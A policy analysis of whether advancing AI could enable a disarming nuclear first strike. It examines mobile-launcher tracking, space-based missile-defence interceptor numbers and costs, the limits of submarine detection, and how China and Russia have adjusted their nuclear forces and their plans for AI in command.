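The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) accepts that tracking and missile defence are too expensive today, but argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude. A country with an AI lead could then build surveillance and defences quickly, while weaker rivals struggled to build countermeasures in time. A tenfold saving would reduce MacDonald's estimate of the cost of tracking launchers to a few tens of billions of dollars, which the United States or China could easily afford.

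The fullest version is an online essay, Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which examines whether such a strike would be technically possible and leaves aside whether a government would order one. Its conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- AI keeps improving at about its recent pace until some time between 2032 and 2038.
- Either the United States or China gets well ahead of the other and stops its methods from leaking.
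- AI takes over most of the work of designing, integrating and preparing systems for mass production, which cuts unit costs by "orders of magnitude".
- The attack comes in peacetime, or before the defender has finished its countermeasures.
- Missile defence stops nearly all of whatever survives.

The assumption about peacetime matters a great deal because, according to Pimpale, Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations and send them out only in a crisis. A surprise attack would therefore need only to destroy the garrisons, without tracking the launchers. If the launchers had already dispersed, Pimpale expects that satellites and image analysis would find most but not all of them. Submarines at sea could still retaliate, and they are harder to find.

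Pimpale acknowledges that the argument is weakest on whether AI can help much with manufacturing. Factories depend on practical knowledge that nobody has written down, so models have little to learn it from. Pimpale also concedes that experiments will eventually limit the pace of research, however good the AI becomes.

### Stopping the survivors

Pimpale argues that missile defence makes the scheme viable because a first strike would not have to destroy every missile. Pimpale puts the present American defence at 44 ground-based interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If five missiles survived, each carrying one warhead, the defence could fire eight interceptors at each and would, in theory, have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five.

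Those odds no longer hold if the missiles carry decoys. If each missile released ten convincing decoys along with its warhead, the defence would have 55 objects to hit and only 44 interceptors. The eight shots at each warhead would also not be independent, because whatever made the first interceptor miss might well make the other seven miss too. Pimpale accepts that current defences are grossly inadequate, and proposes thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit.

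Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released any decoys. President Trump ordered such a system in January 2025 as part of the missile-defence programme now called Golden Dome. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates how many interceptors different versions would need. The main difficulty is that satellites keep moving, so most of them are too far away to reach a missile when it takes off.

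An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time left in the missile's burn once the defence has detected the launch and chosen a target. Russia's Topol, a mobile missile, burns for about 186 seconds. If the defence needs 45 seconds to react and its interceptors fly at four kilometres a second, each can reach 564 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about one part in 510 of the Earth's surface. If the satellites carrying the interceptors were spread evenly, roughly 510 would have to be in orbit for each one in range. Stein and colleagues' model also accounts for latitude and the size of the area the missiles come from, but this simpler version gives the right sense of scale.

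Firing two interceptors at each of five surviving missiles from the same region would therefore take about 5,100 interceptors in orbit. That is half the number of satellites in SpaceX's Starlink internet network, and near the lower end of Stein and colleagues' estimates, which run from several thousand to tens of thousands depending on the threat. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would put almost 200 in range of any one place. A defence that could never stop a full Russian attack might thus stop the missiles that survived a first strike, so a rival has reason to worry about it even if its builders call it purely defensive.

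Missiles can also be made to burn faster. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that the Soviet Union could give up some payload to build a missile that burned for only 100 seconds. An interceptor would then reach only 220 kilometres, and the defence would need more than six times as many satellites.

If AI cut the reaction time from 45 to 15 seconds, the defence would need about a third fewer satellites against the Topol. But Stein and colleagues point out that nobody could make a decision in 15 seconds, and that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch. In a crisis, such a mistake could look like the start of a war.

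Estimates of the cost vary enormously. A 2011 study cited in CSIS's *What Can 24 Satellites Do for U.S. Missile Defense?* put a global constellation of 960 satellites at $282 billion over 20 years, or $294 million each. Stein and colleagues give initial costs of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars for constellations of thousands to tens of thousands of interceptors, which suggests roughly $10 million each. The two estimates count different things, but cheap launches and mass-produced satellites have probably already produced some of the savings that Pimpale expects from AI.

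At $10 million each, 5,100 interceptors would cost $51 billion. About a fifth would fall out of orbit or fail every year, and replacing them would cost another $10 billion annually. For 100,000 interceptors, the initial cost would be $1 trillion and replacements would cost $200 billion a year, which even the United States could hardly afford without the savings that Pimpale predicts.

The defender could respond by building more missiles. For each additional missile that survived the first strike, the attacker would need another 1,020 interceptors in orbit, which would cost about $10 billion, or $1 billion if AI made them ten times cheaper. But if the strike destroys 95 per cent of launchers, the defender has to build 20 to add one survivor. If a missile and its launcher together cost $50 million, those 20 would cost $1 billion, the same as the attacker's cheaper interceptors. Hiding the existing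 launchers better would be far cheaper for the defender. If it cut the attacker's success rate from 95 to 90 per cent, the number of survivors would double from five to ten.

### Nets, decoys and launch on warning

Even Pimpale thinks a defender could put the most effective countermeasures in place within months. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and opaque cloth on top blocks cameras. Decoy launchers would force the attacker to watch and strike many more vehicles. If China added 300 convincing decoys to 100 real launchers, the attacker would need 1,200 to 2,000 warheads, using RAND's figure of three to five per launcher. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each.

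Decoys take effort to run, because they need crews and have to behave like real missiles. But Russia has experience with this kind of protection. Its forces already shield their mobile missiles with a wide range of electronic-warfare systems, according to *Discretion Assured* (Withington, 2022).

Pimpale replies that an attacker could develop new sensors to defeat the nets, such as lasers that detect exhaust gases seeping through the mesh. The defender would then have to build sealed tunnels, replacing a cheap force that could go anywhere with a costly, fixed network of shelters. The United States considered such shelters for its MX missile but abandoned the idea in the 1980s. The point about cost is fair, but the defender only needs to keep the attacker unsure about a few launchers.

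Dispersing launchers would counter the threat to them in their garrisons. If 20 of 100 launchers were always on patrol and the attacker could track only half of those, 10 would survive a surprise attack. A government could order such patrols within days, but sustaining them would strain crews and vehicles and put nuclear missiles on the roads in peacetime.

Launch on warning is the quickest remedy because it needs no new equipment beyond a reliable early-warning system. An attacker who expects it must assume that many of the silos will be empty when its warheads arrive. But Pimpale thinks missiles fired from close by could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to understand the attack and respond. A government that believed this might let junior officers launch without waiting for an order. That would protect its ability to retaliate but also make a mistaken or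 unauthorised launch more likely.

### Confidence that nobody can test

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, have made the best-known case that deterrence will survive AI. They argued on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, that an attacker would have to locate submarines, launchers and silos all at once, with no chance to rehearse. Lalwani imagined officials telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. She doubted that he would believe them, or that he would risk the country on it if he did.

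A statistical calculation supports her. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, its owners need about 3,000 successful trials in a row. An attacker could run part of this test in peacetime by following launchers during exercises and counting how often it lost track of one. That would not reveal which vehicles were decoys, or how crews would behave once they expected a war. A defender that suspected it was being watched could even move its launchers predictably for years to give the attacker false confidence.

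Leaders have also declined to use such an advantage before. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to the fear that the public would not tolerate an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

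American policy has not always followed that school. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing official view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On this view, the ability to destroy most of a rival's missiles is worth having even if some survive. Most academic specialists disagree because they think even a few warheads would make any victory meaningless. Winter-Levy regards the choice as political because technical analysis cannot determine how much damage a country would accept.

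The disagreement matters most in a crisis. A leader in peacetime can avoid all damage by doing nothing, so even one surviving enemy missile is a strong reason not to attack. A leader convinced that the other side is about to strike no longer has that choice. Under Schelling's "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", a leader who expects 100 units of damage if the other side attacks first, and only five if he does, has reason to strike once he thinks the chance of an attack is just over 5 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the temptation, because the first five warheads would fall on the largest cities and do far more than a twentieth of the harm that 100 would do. Even so, a capability that no sane leader would use in peacetime could make a crisis much more dangerous.

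### Whether an AI leader could outrun the defence

Pimpale argues that a country with better AI could overcome all these countermeasures by designing a reply to each one faster than its rival could think of the next. Pimpale estimates that such a country would need two to five years to gain a decisive advantage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani partly agree. They say the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt, and that dangerous "windows" could open if it does. A sudden leap in AI could change their assessment.

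Two to five years would be very fast for a weapons programme. Major American programmes take 11 years on average to reach initial capability, so AI would have to cut at least six years, including some of the time now spent on testing and construction. Satellites could be deployed faster because factories can produce them in large numbers. Starlink has put more than 10,000 into orbit in about seven years, or roughly 1,400 a year. At that rate, a constellation of 5,100 interceptors would take about three and a half years even without help from AI, not counting replacements. Deploying 100,000 in five years would require launching 14 times as many satellites a year as Starlink has.

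The smaller constellation could therefore be produced in time, but not in secret. Russia and China would see thousands of satellites going up and would have years to cover roads with nets, build decoys and put more launchers on patrol, which Pimpale says takes months. The attacker could try to disguise the satellites, as Pimpale suggests, but would have to keep thousands of engineers quiet for years. Its AI might take only a week to design sensors that defeat the nets, but the attacker would still have to build them and put them into orbit.

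The attacker would also have to stay ahead in AI throughout. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China by about seven months. With a lead of that size, China would have equally capable AI well before the United States finished even a two-year programme. Pimpale expects the lead to grow as AI systems help to build their successors and governments keep their methods secret. This is possible but has not happened yet. Russia is more exposed because it has no comparable AI industry, although simple defences such as hanging mesh over roads would not require advanced AI.

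Winter-Levy points out that better software for analysing images a state already collects could be almost invisible to rivals, unlike new sensors or interceptors. It could improve tracking within weeks, but it would not stop missiles that survived the strike. The attacker would therefore be most likely to achieve surprise when it was least protected against retaliation.

The defender would not know whether the advance had happened. As a precaution, it could cover more roads and build more decoys, which would protect its missiles without threatening anyone.

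## Whether AI could make ballistic-missile submarines detectable

An attacker that destroyed every silo and mobile launcher would still face the missiles on submarines at sea. Ballistic-missile submarines (SSBNs) are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy because an enemy doesn't know where they are. AI and new sensors are very unlikely to make the oceans "transparent" for at least the next 20 years, according to two studies from 2025 and 2026 that examined the sensors in detail. Some analysts still expect this to happen within decades.

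### Why submarines survive

Seawater absorbs light, radar and most radio waves, so the satellites that look for missile trucks cannot see a submarine deep below the surface. Submarines also have far more room to hide than trucks do. American ballistic-missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). If a searcher loses track of one moving at 10 kilometres an hour, a day later it could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres.

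A submarine in port has none of this protection, and most countries keep only some of theirs at sea in peacetime. According to Pimpale, the United States usually has eight or nine at sea. A surprise attacker would therefore have to find only a few submarines, but all of them at about the same time.

Ballistic-missile submarines have been vulnerable at sea before. Late in the Cold War, American attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, followed Soviet missile submarines out of port and stayed behind them. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that his side could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". Soviet submarines were noisy and left from a few known bases. AI would have to make up for decades of work on quieter machinery to threaten today's submarines in the same way.

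### Listening

Passive sonar listens for the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It emits no sound that could reveal the listener, so it is the main tool for following a submarine in secret. But modern submarines are so quiet that in 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

AI can help most with sorting sonar data, because sensors already collect more sound than people can sort. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist quoted in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024), thinks this sorting is the main difficulty in hunting submarines, rather than a lack of good sensors. Sonar software may have to classify sounds as submarine or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. At a million classifications an hour, an error rate of one in a million would produce 24 false alarms a day. Operators can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses faint submarines.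 Software that recognises patterns better could reduce false alarms without missing as many submarines.

If AI allowed a sensor to pick out sounds ten times fainter, the sensor could detect a submarine about 3.2 times as far away. This assumes that sound spreads evenly in all directions, so its intensity falls with the square of distance. Making the submarine ten times quieter would cancel the gain. Seasonal changes in background noise could also outweigh it, since noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

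Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines would need to find five Chinese or Russian missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. If they searched at 10 kilometres an hour and detected anything within 10 kilometres, they could cover the area in 63 days, but a moving target can slip into water they have already searched. They would need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding any particular submarine. The chance of having found all five would be about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180 days.

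If AI let the hunters hear 3.2 times as far, the search would shrink from 180 days to 57. That is still far too slow for a disarming strike, and the hunters would have to keep following each submarine they found until they had found the last. The example also favours the hunters by assuming that they know which part of the sea each submarine is patrolling, have no false alarms and are not being hunted themselves. An area ten times larger, closer to what American submarines use, would take about five years to search at the original range.

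Better software cannot track a target if the sensors supply too little information. Tracking programs link successive detections into a path, but false alarms can also form convincing paths. Beyond a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can lose its target even with unlimited computing power.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it can steer clear. Navies can reduce this problem by placing many silent receivers away from the transmitter, an arrangement called multistatic sonar. The submarine's crew can then locate the transmitter but not the receivers. Stefanick expects multistatic sonar to be among the most cost-effective methods over the next 20 years, mainly for states guarding waters near their own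 coasts.

### How far a better magnetic sensor reaches

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Magnetic sensors on patrol aircraft have a range of only about a kilometre, so the aircraft use them to identify a submarine that sonar has already roughly located. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor ten times more sensitive has only 2.15 times the range.

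The table starts from an illustrative range of 500 metres, so each sensor covers a circle of 0.785 square kilometres. The last column shows a single row of sensors across a strait 250 kilometres wide, about the width of the Miyako Strait between China's coastal seas and the Pacific.

| Sensitivity | Range | Sensors to cover 1 million sq km | Sensors across a 250 km strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 m | 1.3 million | 250 |
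| 10 times better | 1.08 km | 270,000 | 116 |
| 1,000 times better | 5 km | 12,700 | 25 |
| 64,000 times better | 20 km | 800 | 7 |

These are minimum numbers. Circles have to overlap to leave no gaps, which adds about a fifth to the ocean figures. Differences in depth add more. If the submarine passes 300 metres above or below a sensor with a range of 500 metres, the sensor's horizontal reach shrinks to 400 metres, and the baseline rises from 1.3 million sensors to 2 million. Much of the ocean is about four kilometres deep, so sensors on the seabed would miss a submarine near the surface unless they were more than 500 times better. A navy would have to moor them at several depths instead.

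Even the 270,000 better sensors would be very hard to run. If their batteries lasted five years, ships would have to replace about 150 sensors a day. If each sensor gave one false alarm a year, headquarters would receive 740 a day. The sensors would also have to send their detections by cable or sound, because radio barely works underwater.

Waves and changes in the Earth's field create magnetic noise, which a more sensitive sensor also picks up. AI could help by comparing readings from neighbouring sensors and subtracting the noise they share. But removing nine-tenths of the noise would again multiply the detection range by only 2.15.

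Some researchers claim that quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure very weak fields, could detect a submarine at six kilometres. A September 2025 article on the website of City St George's, University of London, puts the theoretical range at tens of kilometres. A sensor that can detect a submarine at one kilometre would need to be 216 times more sensitive to detect it at six kilometres, and 8,000 times more sensitive at 20. The added sensitivity would also make the sensor easier to fool, because it would respond to distant decoys.

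A strait is much easier to watch than the open ocean because a submarine passing through must cross any line of sensors laid across it. Chinese naval researchers estimated that a large American seabed sonar array could detect a slow submarine near the Miyako Strait at a range of between 5 and 63 kilometres, depending on the conditions and the method. Covering the strait would therefore take between two and 25 arrays. But the arrays cannot detect a submarine that crossed before monitoring began, and an enemy can jam them or cut their cables.

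### Wakes, lasers and drones

A submarine stirs the water behind it, and the disturbance sometimes reaches the surface, where radar on an aircraft or satellite might detect it. Starting in the 1970s, American and Soviet scientists put great effort into this idea. In both recent Chinese simulations and published American work, the chance of detection falls sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. AI might recognise fainter wakes, but only if some trace reaches the surface.

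Lasers can penetrate a short way into the water. Chinese scientists have proposed a satellite laser to study the upper ocean, and their phrase "transparent ocean" alarmed some Western analysts. Stefanick calculates that a laser able to search for submarines from orbit would need about two kilowatts of power, a fifth as much as the smallest laser weapons. Clouds, which would block the laser, cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, and any object ten metres across would give a false contact.

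Underwater drones could carry sonar or magnetic sensors to places where a fixed network would be impractical. Stefanick imagines a relay in which one drone follows a submarine until its energy runs low, then signals another to take over. If drones could signal each other over 10 kilometres, a navy would need one every 10 kilometres, or about 100,000 across 10 million square kilometres. AI might steer the drones well and make them cheaper to design, but the navy would need just as many unless they could also communicate over longer distances, and louder signals would warn the submarine.

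Drones also have limited endurance. Chinese researchers estimated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. That is less than 13 days of travel, whereas a missile submarine stays at sea for months.

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that drones will steadily close in on missile submarines, and questions whether navies can afford to stay ahead of them. This worry is most convincing near ports, where a drone can wait outside a base instead of searching an ocean, although the navy that owns the base can search for the drone.

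### The transparent-oceans debate

The best-known forecast is *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), from the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics. It uses a model that combines judgements about many pieces of evidence, and concludes that the oceans are likely, and in some respects very likely, to be transparent by the 2050s. The paper calls the model "inherently subjective" and says that revisions are expected.

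Others expect this sooner. An article published by both City St George's and the UK Defence Journal suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. The comparison is misleading because no known signal travels through seawater as reliably as radar does through hundreds of kilometres of air. The article's better idea is to turn undersea internet cables into microphones by measuring tiny strains in their optical fibres, which would avoid placing thousands of new sensors, at least near the cables.

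Reviews of each technology give much less cause for concern. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the gains are "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". In a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez said that quantum sensors do not address the present technical limits, while satellites and lasers would need implausible advances. A January review by Finabel (2026), a European body that promotes cooperation between armies, also found that states still lack the means to counter submarines effectively.

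*China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Tye Graham and Peter Singer, describes a Chinese plan for sensors in five layers from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared ocean data and tracks in real time during anti-submarine drills near Vladivostok. Graham and Singer regard the drills as an early demonstration of an automated network that China wants to extend across several seas. Such a network requires data sharing, but sharing data doesn't show that the two navies could find a quiet submarine that was trying to hide.

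Part of the disagreement is about how far ahead to look. Sanchez judged known technologies, while the Australian model allowed for broad scientific progress over three decades. The sceptics are more convincing about the next 20 years, because they show which physical limit stops each method. They cannot rule out a discovery in the 2050s, and the new American submarines are due to serve until 2084. Such a discovery would come sooner if undersea sensing advanced ten times faster, as in OpenAI's example, but that speed-up is an assumption.

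### Who can hide

Missile submarines can get quieter, but further quieting gains little once a submarine makes less noise than the surrounding sea. Stefanick expects maintenance to matter more than new designs. A state can also enlarge the patrol area, since doubling it doubles the time a searcher needs. Climate change may help too, as *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found in simulations that warming water would shorten the range of sonar in most of the areas studied.

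The United States protects its missile submarines by making them quiet and hiding them in the open ocean, so it doesn't have to tie up warships guarding them. Stefanick calls these submarines essentially invulnerable at sea. Russia and China instead keep theirs in protected waters near home, known as bastions, where aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors can threaten an intruder. If these defences find intruders at three times the rate at which an intruder finds missile submarines, they will find the intruder first three times out of four. A missile submarine's crew who suspect they are being followed can lead the follower past friendly sensors.

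AI may help the defenders of a bastion more than it helps the hunters. The defenders can train their software on years of recordings from the same waters. They can also use decoys. The Russian design bureau Rubin says its Surrogat drone can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres. AI could generate convincing false sounds for decoys, although playing a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker may work nearly as well.

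Russia's and China's submarines still have weaknesses. Finland's entry into NATO put Russia's northern submarine bases within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory. China's submarines have been noisier than American ones, and to reach the open Pacific they have to pass through straits that the United States and Japan watch. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, said that the United States and its allies have long had the advantage in hunting submarines. But James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not be sure of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun.

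The United States also has fewer attack submarines than it once did, with 50 in service in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. Sending ten after China's missile submarines and ten after Russia's, as in Stefanick's example, would take 40 per cent of the force. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would need many of its attack submarines to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

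Britain and France each have four missile submarines and normally keep at least one at sea. The submarines are quiet and can use the open Atlantic, but each country depends on very few of them. If only one British submarine were on patrol, an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of finding any one submarine would have a 30 per cent chance of finding Britain's whole force at sea. The same attacker would have almost no chance of finding all of eight American submarines. Britain would suffer most from such a loss because it has no other nuclear weapons of its own.

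An attacker might also try to stop launch orders from reaching submarines. Pimpale says that the United States relies on very-low-frequency radio to reach submerged submarines, and that its land-based transmitters are easy targets. Backup aircraft can send the same signals, but at about a ninth of the power. Losing these links would probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it. British submarines, for example, carry letters from the prime minister that tell commanders what to do if the government is destroyed.

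### Fear of a secret breakthrough

A state could become convinced that its submarines were exposed even if nobody could find them, because better sonar software, like better image-analysis software, would be hard to detect from outside. The reassuring studies rely on unclassified research, so they cannot exclude a secret advance. The Soviet Union, for example, learned how well the Americans could follow its submarines partly from a ring of Americans spying for it.

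A chance encounter could be enough to cause alarm. Suppose leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival can track their missile submarines, and then a foreign attack submarine appears close to one of them. If such encounters would happen on 5 per cent of patrols by luck, but on 90 per cent if the rival could track the submarines, the leaders should raise their estimate from 5 to about 49 per cent. They might send every submarine to sea as a precaution, and the rival could mistake this for preparation to attack.

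American policy could add to such fears. In 2018 the commander of US forces in the Pacific said that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered". Bradford Dismukes, a specialist in naval strategy, wrote in 2020 that the US Navy had made known that it was considering attacks on Russia's missile submarines in their bastions. Even without such a plan, American commanders hunting Chinese attack submarines in a conventional war could find, and perhaps sink, a missile submarine by mistake. Chinese leaders might then conclude that the United States had learned to track all their missile submarines.

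A navy worried that its submarines have become detectable can look for evidence by measuring how much noise they make, testing new sensors against them and searching the water behind them for anything following them. A network that could watch a whole ocean would be hard to hide, since it would need either very many drones and seabed sensors or powerful satellites whose radar or laser signals others could detect. It would be much harder to rule out that an adversary had better software for its existing sonar, but the adversary would still need to get a sensor close enough to hear the submarine.

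## How China and Russia respond to fear of a disarming strike

Chinese and Russian leaders cannot inspect American tracking software, so they must decide how much to spend and how much risk to run to protect their forces from a threat that may not exist. Both governments have changed their nuclear forces in ways that would suit a state afraid of a disarming strike, but most of the changes began before today's AI, and missile defence explains several of them better than AI does.

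### China's silos and warheads

In 2021, analysts studying commercial satellite images found that China was building about 300 missile silos in three desert fields. Until then it had only about 20 silos and relied mainly on mobile launchers. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), China has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035, which would mean adding about 100 a year. The Pentagon says China is also moving towards launch on warning, which the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike".

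Building many silos forces an attacker to use more warheads, even though silos do not hide missiles from AI. At the accuracy Lieber and Press describe, an attacker who fired two warheads at each of 300 silos would use 600, more than a third of the warheads New START allowed. About three missiles would survive on average, and the attacker would have only a 5 per cent chance of destroying all 300.

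If China launched on warning, however, it could fire up to 300 missiles from its silos instead of three. That gives Chinese leaders a strong reason to act on an alarm. They would also have to keep warheads on the missiles in peacetime, which would remove the delay that comes from storing them separately now.

Fear of AI could have contributed to China's decision to build missile silos. If Chinese planners expected American satellites to be able to track their missile trucks soon, they had reason to put fewer missiles on trucks and more in silos. The timing is consistent with this, since the Pentagon began its Maven AI programme in 2017. But China had worried about accurate American weapons and missile defences for much longer, and a larger force is an obvious response to both.

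China may also want more warheads for reasons unrelated to a disarming strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that most Chinese analysts believe Russia's vague nuclear threats have deterred Western escalation. A government that believed this might want a bigger arsenal for leverage in a war over Taiwan, or as a mark of great-power status.

Official Chinese statements about AI don't help much in choosing between these explanations. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China said that humans must take ultimate responsibility and keep weapons under control "to prevent unauthorized actions". That statement concerns who controls a weapon, not whether AI could find Chinese launchers. Chinese military researchers who studied the Iran campaign were more concerned with survival, but nobody has shown that their advice has changed China's nuclear force.

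### Perimeter and Russia's new weapons

Russia inherited Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear response. The Soviet Union built it to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

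Specialists call Perimeter semi-automatic because a person still had to decide whether to launch. Most accounts say the system would fire rockets to broadcast the launch order, but specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Perimeter could have made a crisis safer. A leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if he waited too long and was killed. This assurance was valuable in a country where probably no more than three people could order a launch.

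The system could have registered some other disaster as an attack. Suppose that in a crisis there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the sensors falsely report an explosion and a one-in-100 chance that the communications link fails. If the two failures are independent, both will happen in one crisis out of 100,000. But an accident with a warhead near a command centre could both set off the sensors and cut the link, leaving the officer in the bunker as the only safeguard.

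Perimeter shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders may automate part of its retaliation. The Soviet Union built it decades before today's AI, so it is not evidence of a reaction to AI.

Russia's newer weapons include a nuclear-powered cruise missile, gliding warheads that manoeuvre at very high speed, and Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the newer weapons as ways around missile defences. When Vladimir Putin presented several of them in 2018, he blamed the American decision to leave the treaty that had limited such defences.

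The designs support Putin's explanation. An underwater vehicle avoids interceptors in space, but it does not help a missile truck hide from a satellite. A government mainly worried about AI tracking would probably spend its money on decoys, road covers and extra patrols. Golden Dome cannot have caused these weapons, because President Trump ordered it seven years after Putin's speech. But it gives Russia a new reason to keep building them, and in May 2025 China and Russia jointly called it "deeply destabilizing".

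AI features more clearly in Russia's plans for military command. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) collects statements by Russian leaders and experts. In 2021, researchers at a defence ministry centre said that Russia should use AI to support decisions about its strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final say. That year Putin called for AI to help commanders at all levels, and in 2024 he approved a longer national AI strategy. Zatsepina also cites Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, who says Russia already fears falling behind the United States and China.

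This is the most direct response to AI in either country, but it consists mainly of plans and speeches. Zatsepina does not say what Russia has put into service. Russian officials also boast about AI, and a deputy defence minister has said Russia could lead the world in it.

Zatsepina is most worried that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it includes acting early to stop an opponent. If Russia dispersed its missiles early in a crisis to hold NATO back, software built on Western ideas of deterrence might classify the move as preparation for an attack.

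The mistake is plausible, but human analysts already make it, and Zatsepina gives no case in which software made it worse. Analysts could also tell a model to consider both meanings. They would still have trouble predicting what Russia would do, because its 2024 nuclear policy calls for keeping opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

### Separating AI from other causes

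The judgements in the last two columns are rough, since neither government publishes the reasoning behind its nuclear forces.

| Change | When outsiders learned of it | Most likely cause | AI's likely part in causing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | After the Cold War | Fear of an attack that kills the leaders | None |
| Russia's new delivery systems | Mainly 2018 | Missile defence | Little |
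| China's silo fields | 2021 | Accurate weapons, missile defence and perhaps status | Possible, but undocumented |
| China's move towards launch on warning | Around 2020 | Vulnerable silos and a wish for faster retaliation | Possible, but undocumented |
| Russian plans for AI in command | Mainly 2021 onwards | Fear of falling behind | Large |

AI could still add to the effect of missile defence, and planners would not need to separate the two when deciding how many missiles they need. Suppose a state has 400 missiles, 10 per cent would survive a first strike, and interceptors would stop half the survivors. Twenty would reach their targets. If AI improved the attacker's tracking and halved the number of survivors, only ten would get through, and the state would need 800 missiles to restore the original 20. It would also need 800 if the attacker instead improved its interceptors so that half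 as many missiles got through.

### Which states take risks with AI

Fear of a disarming strike could also change how a state uses AI. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the less confident a nuclear power is that it could retaliate, the more likely it is to adopt AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed.

A state with exposed forces can gain more from an automated launch system than a state with submarines safely at sea. Suppose the system carries a 1 per cent risk of accidental war for either state. It raises the first state's chance of being able to retaliate from 50 to 95 per cent, but the second's only from 98 to 99 per cent.

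Horowitz thinks the danger also depends on whether people's trust in AI matches its performance. Users often trust a new technology too much at first. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted their identification software too much and shot down friendly aircraft. After such failures, trust can fall below what an improved technology deserves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked. With experience, expectations should eventually come to match performance, a process Horowitz calls calibration.

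An officer in a missile-warning centre who trusts the software too much might pass on a false alarm that Stanislav Petrov would have dismissed, while one who trusts it too little might ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz suggests that slight distrust of the software could be a useful safeguard.

Laboratory evidence supports the worry that people trust automation too much. Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people given a highly reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

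Officers may never learn when to trust nuclear warning software, however. Pilots and drivers learn this by seeing a machine succeed and fail many times, but no officer has seen a real nuclear attack on a warning screen. Developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, and users could learn little about how it would perform in a real attack from years without one.

Horowitz supports the link with second-strike confidence mainly by comparing Russia with the United States. Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, so it may depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. It has shown interest in nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and bombers. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its new B-21 bomber, and the general then in charge of its nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop".

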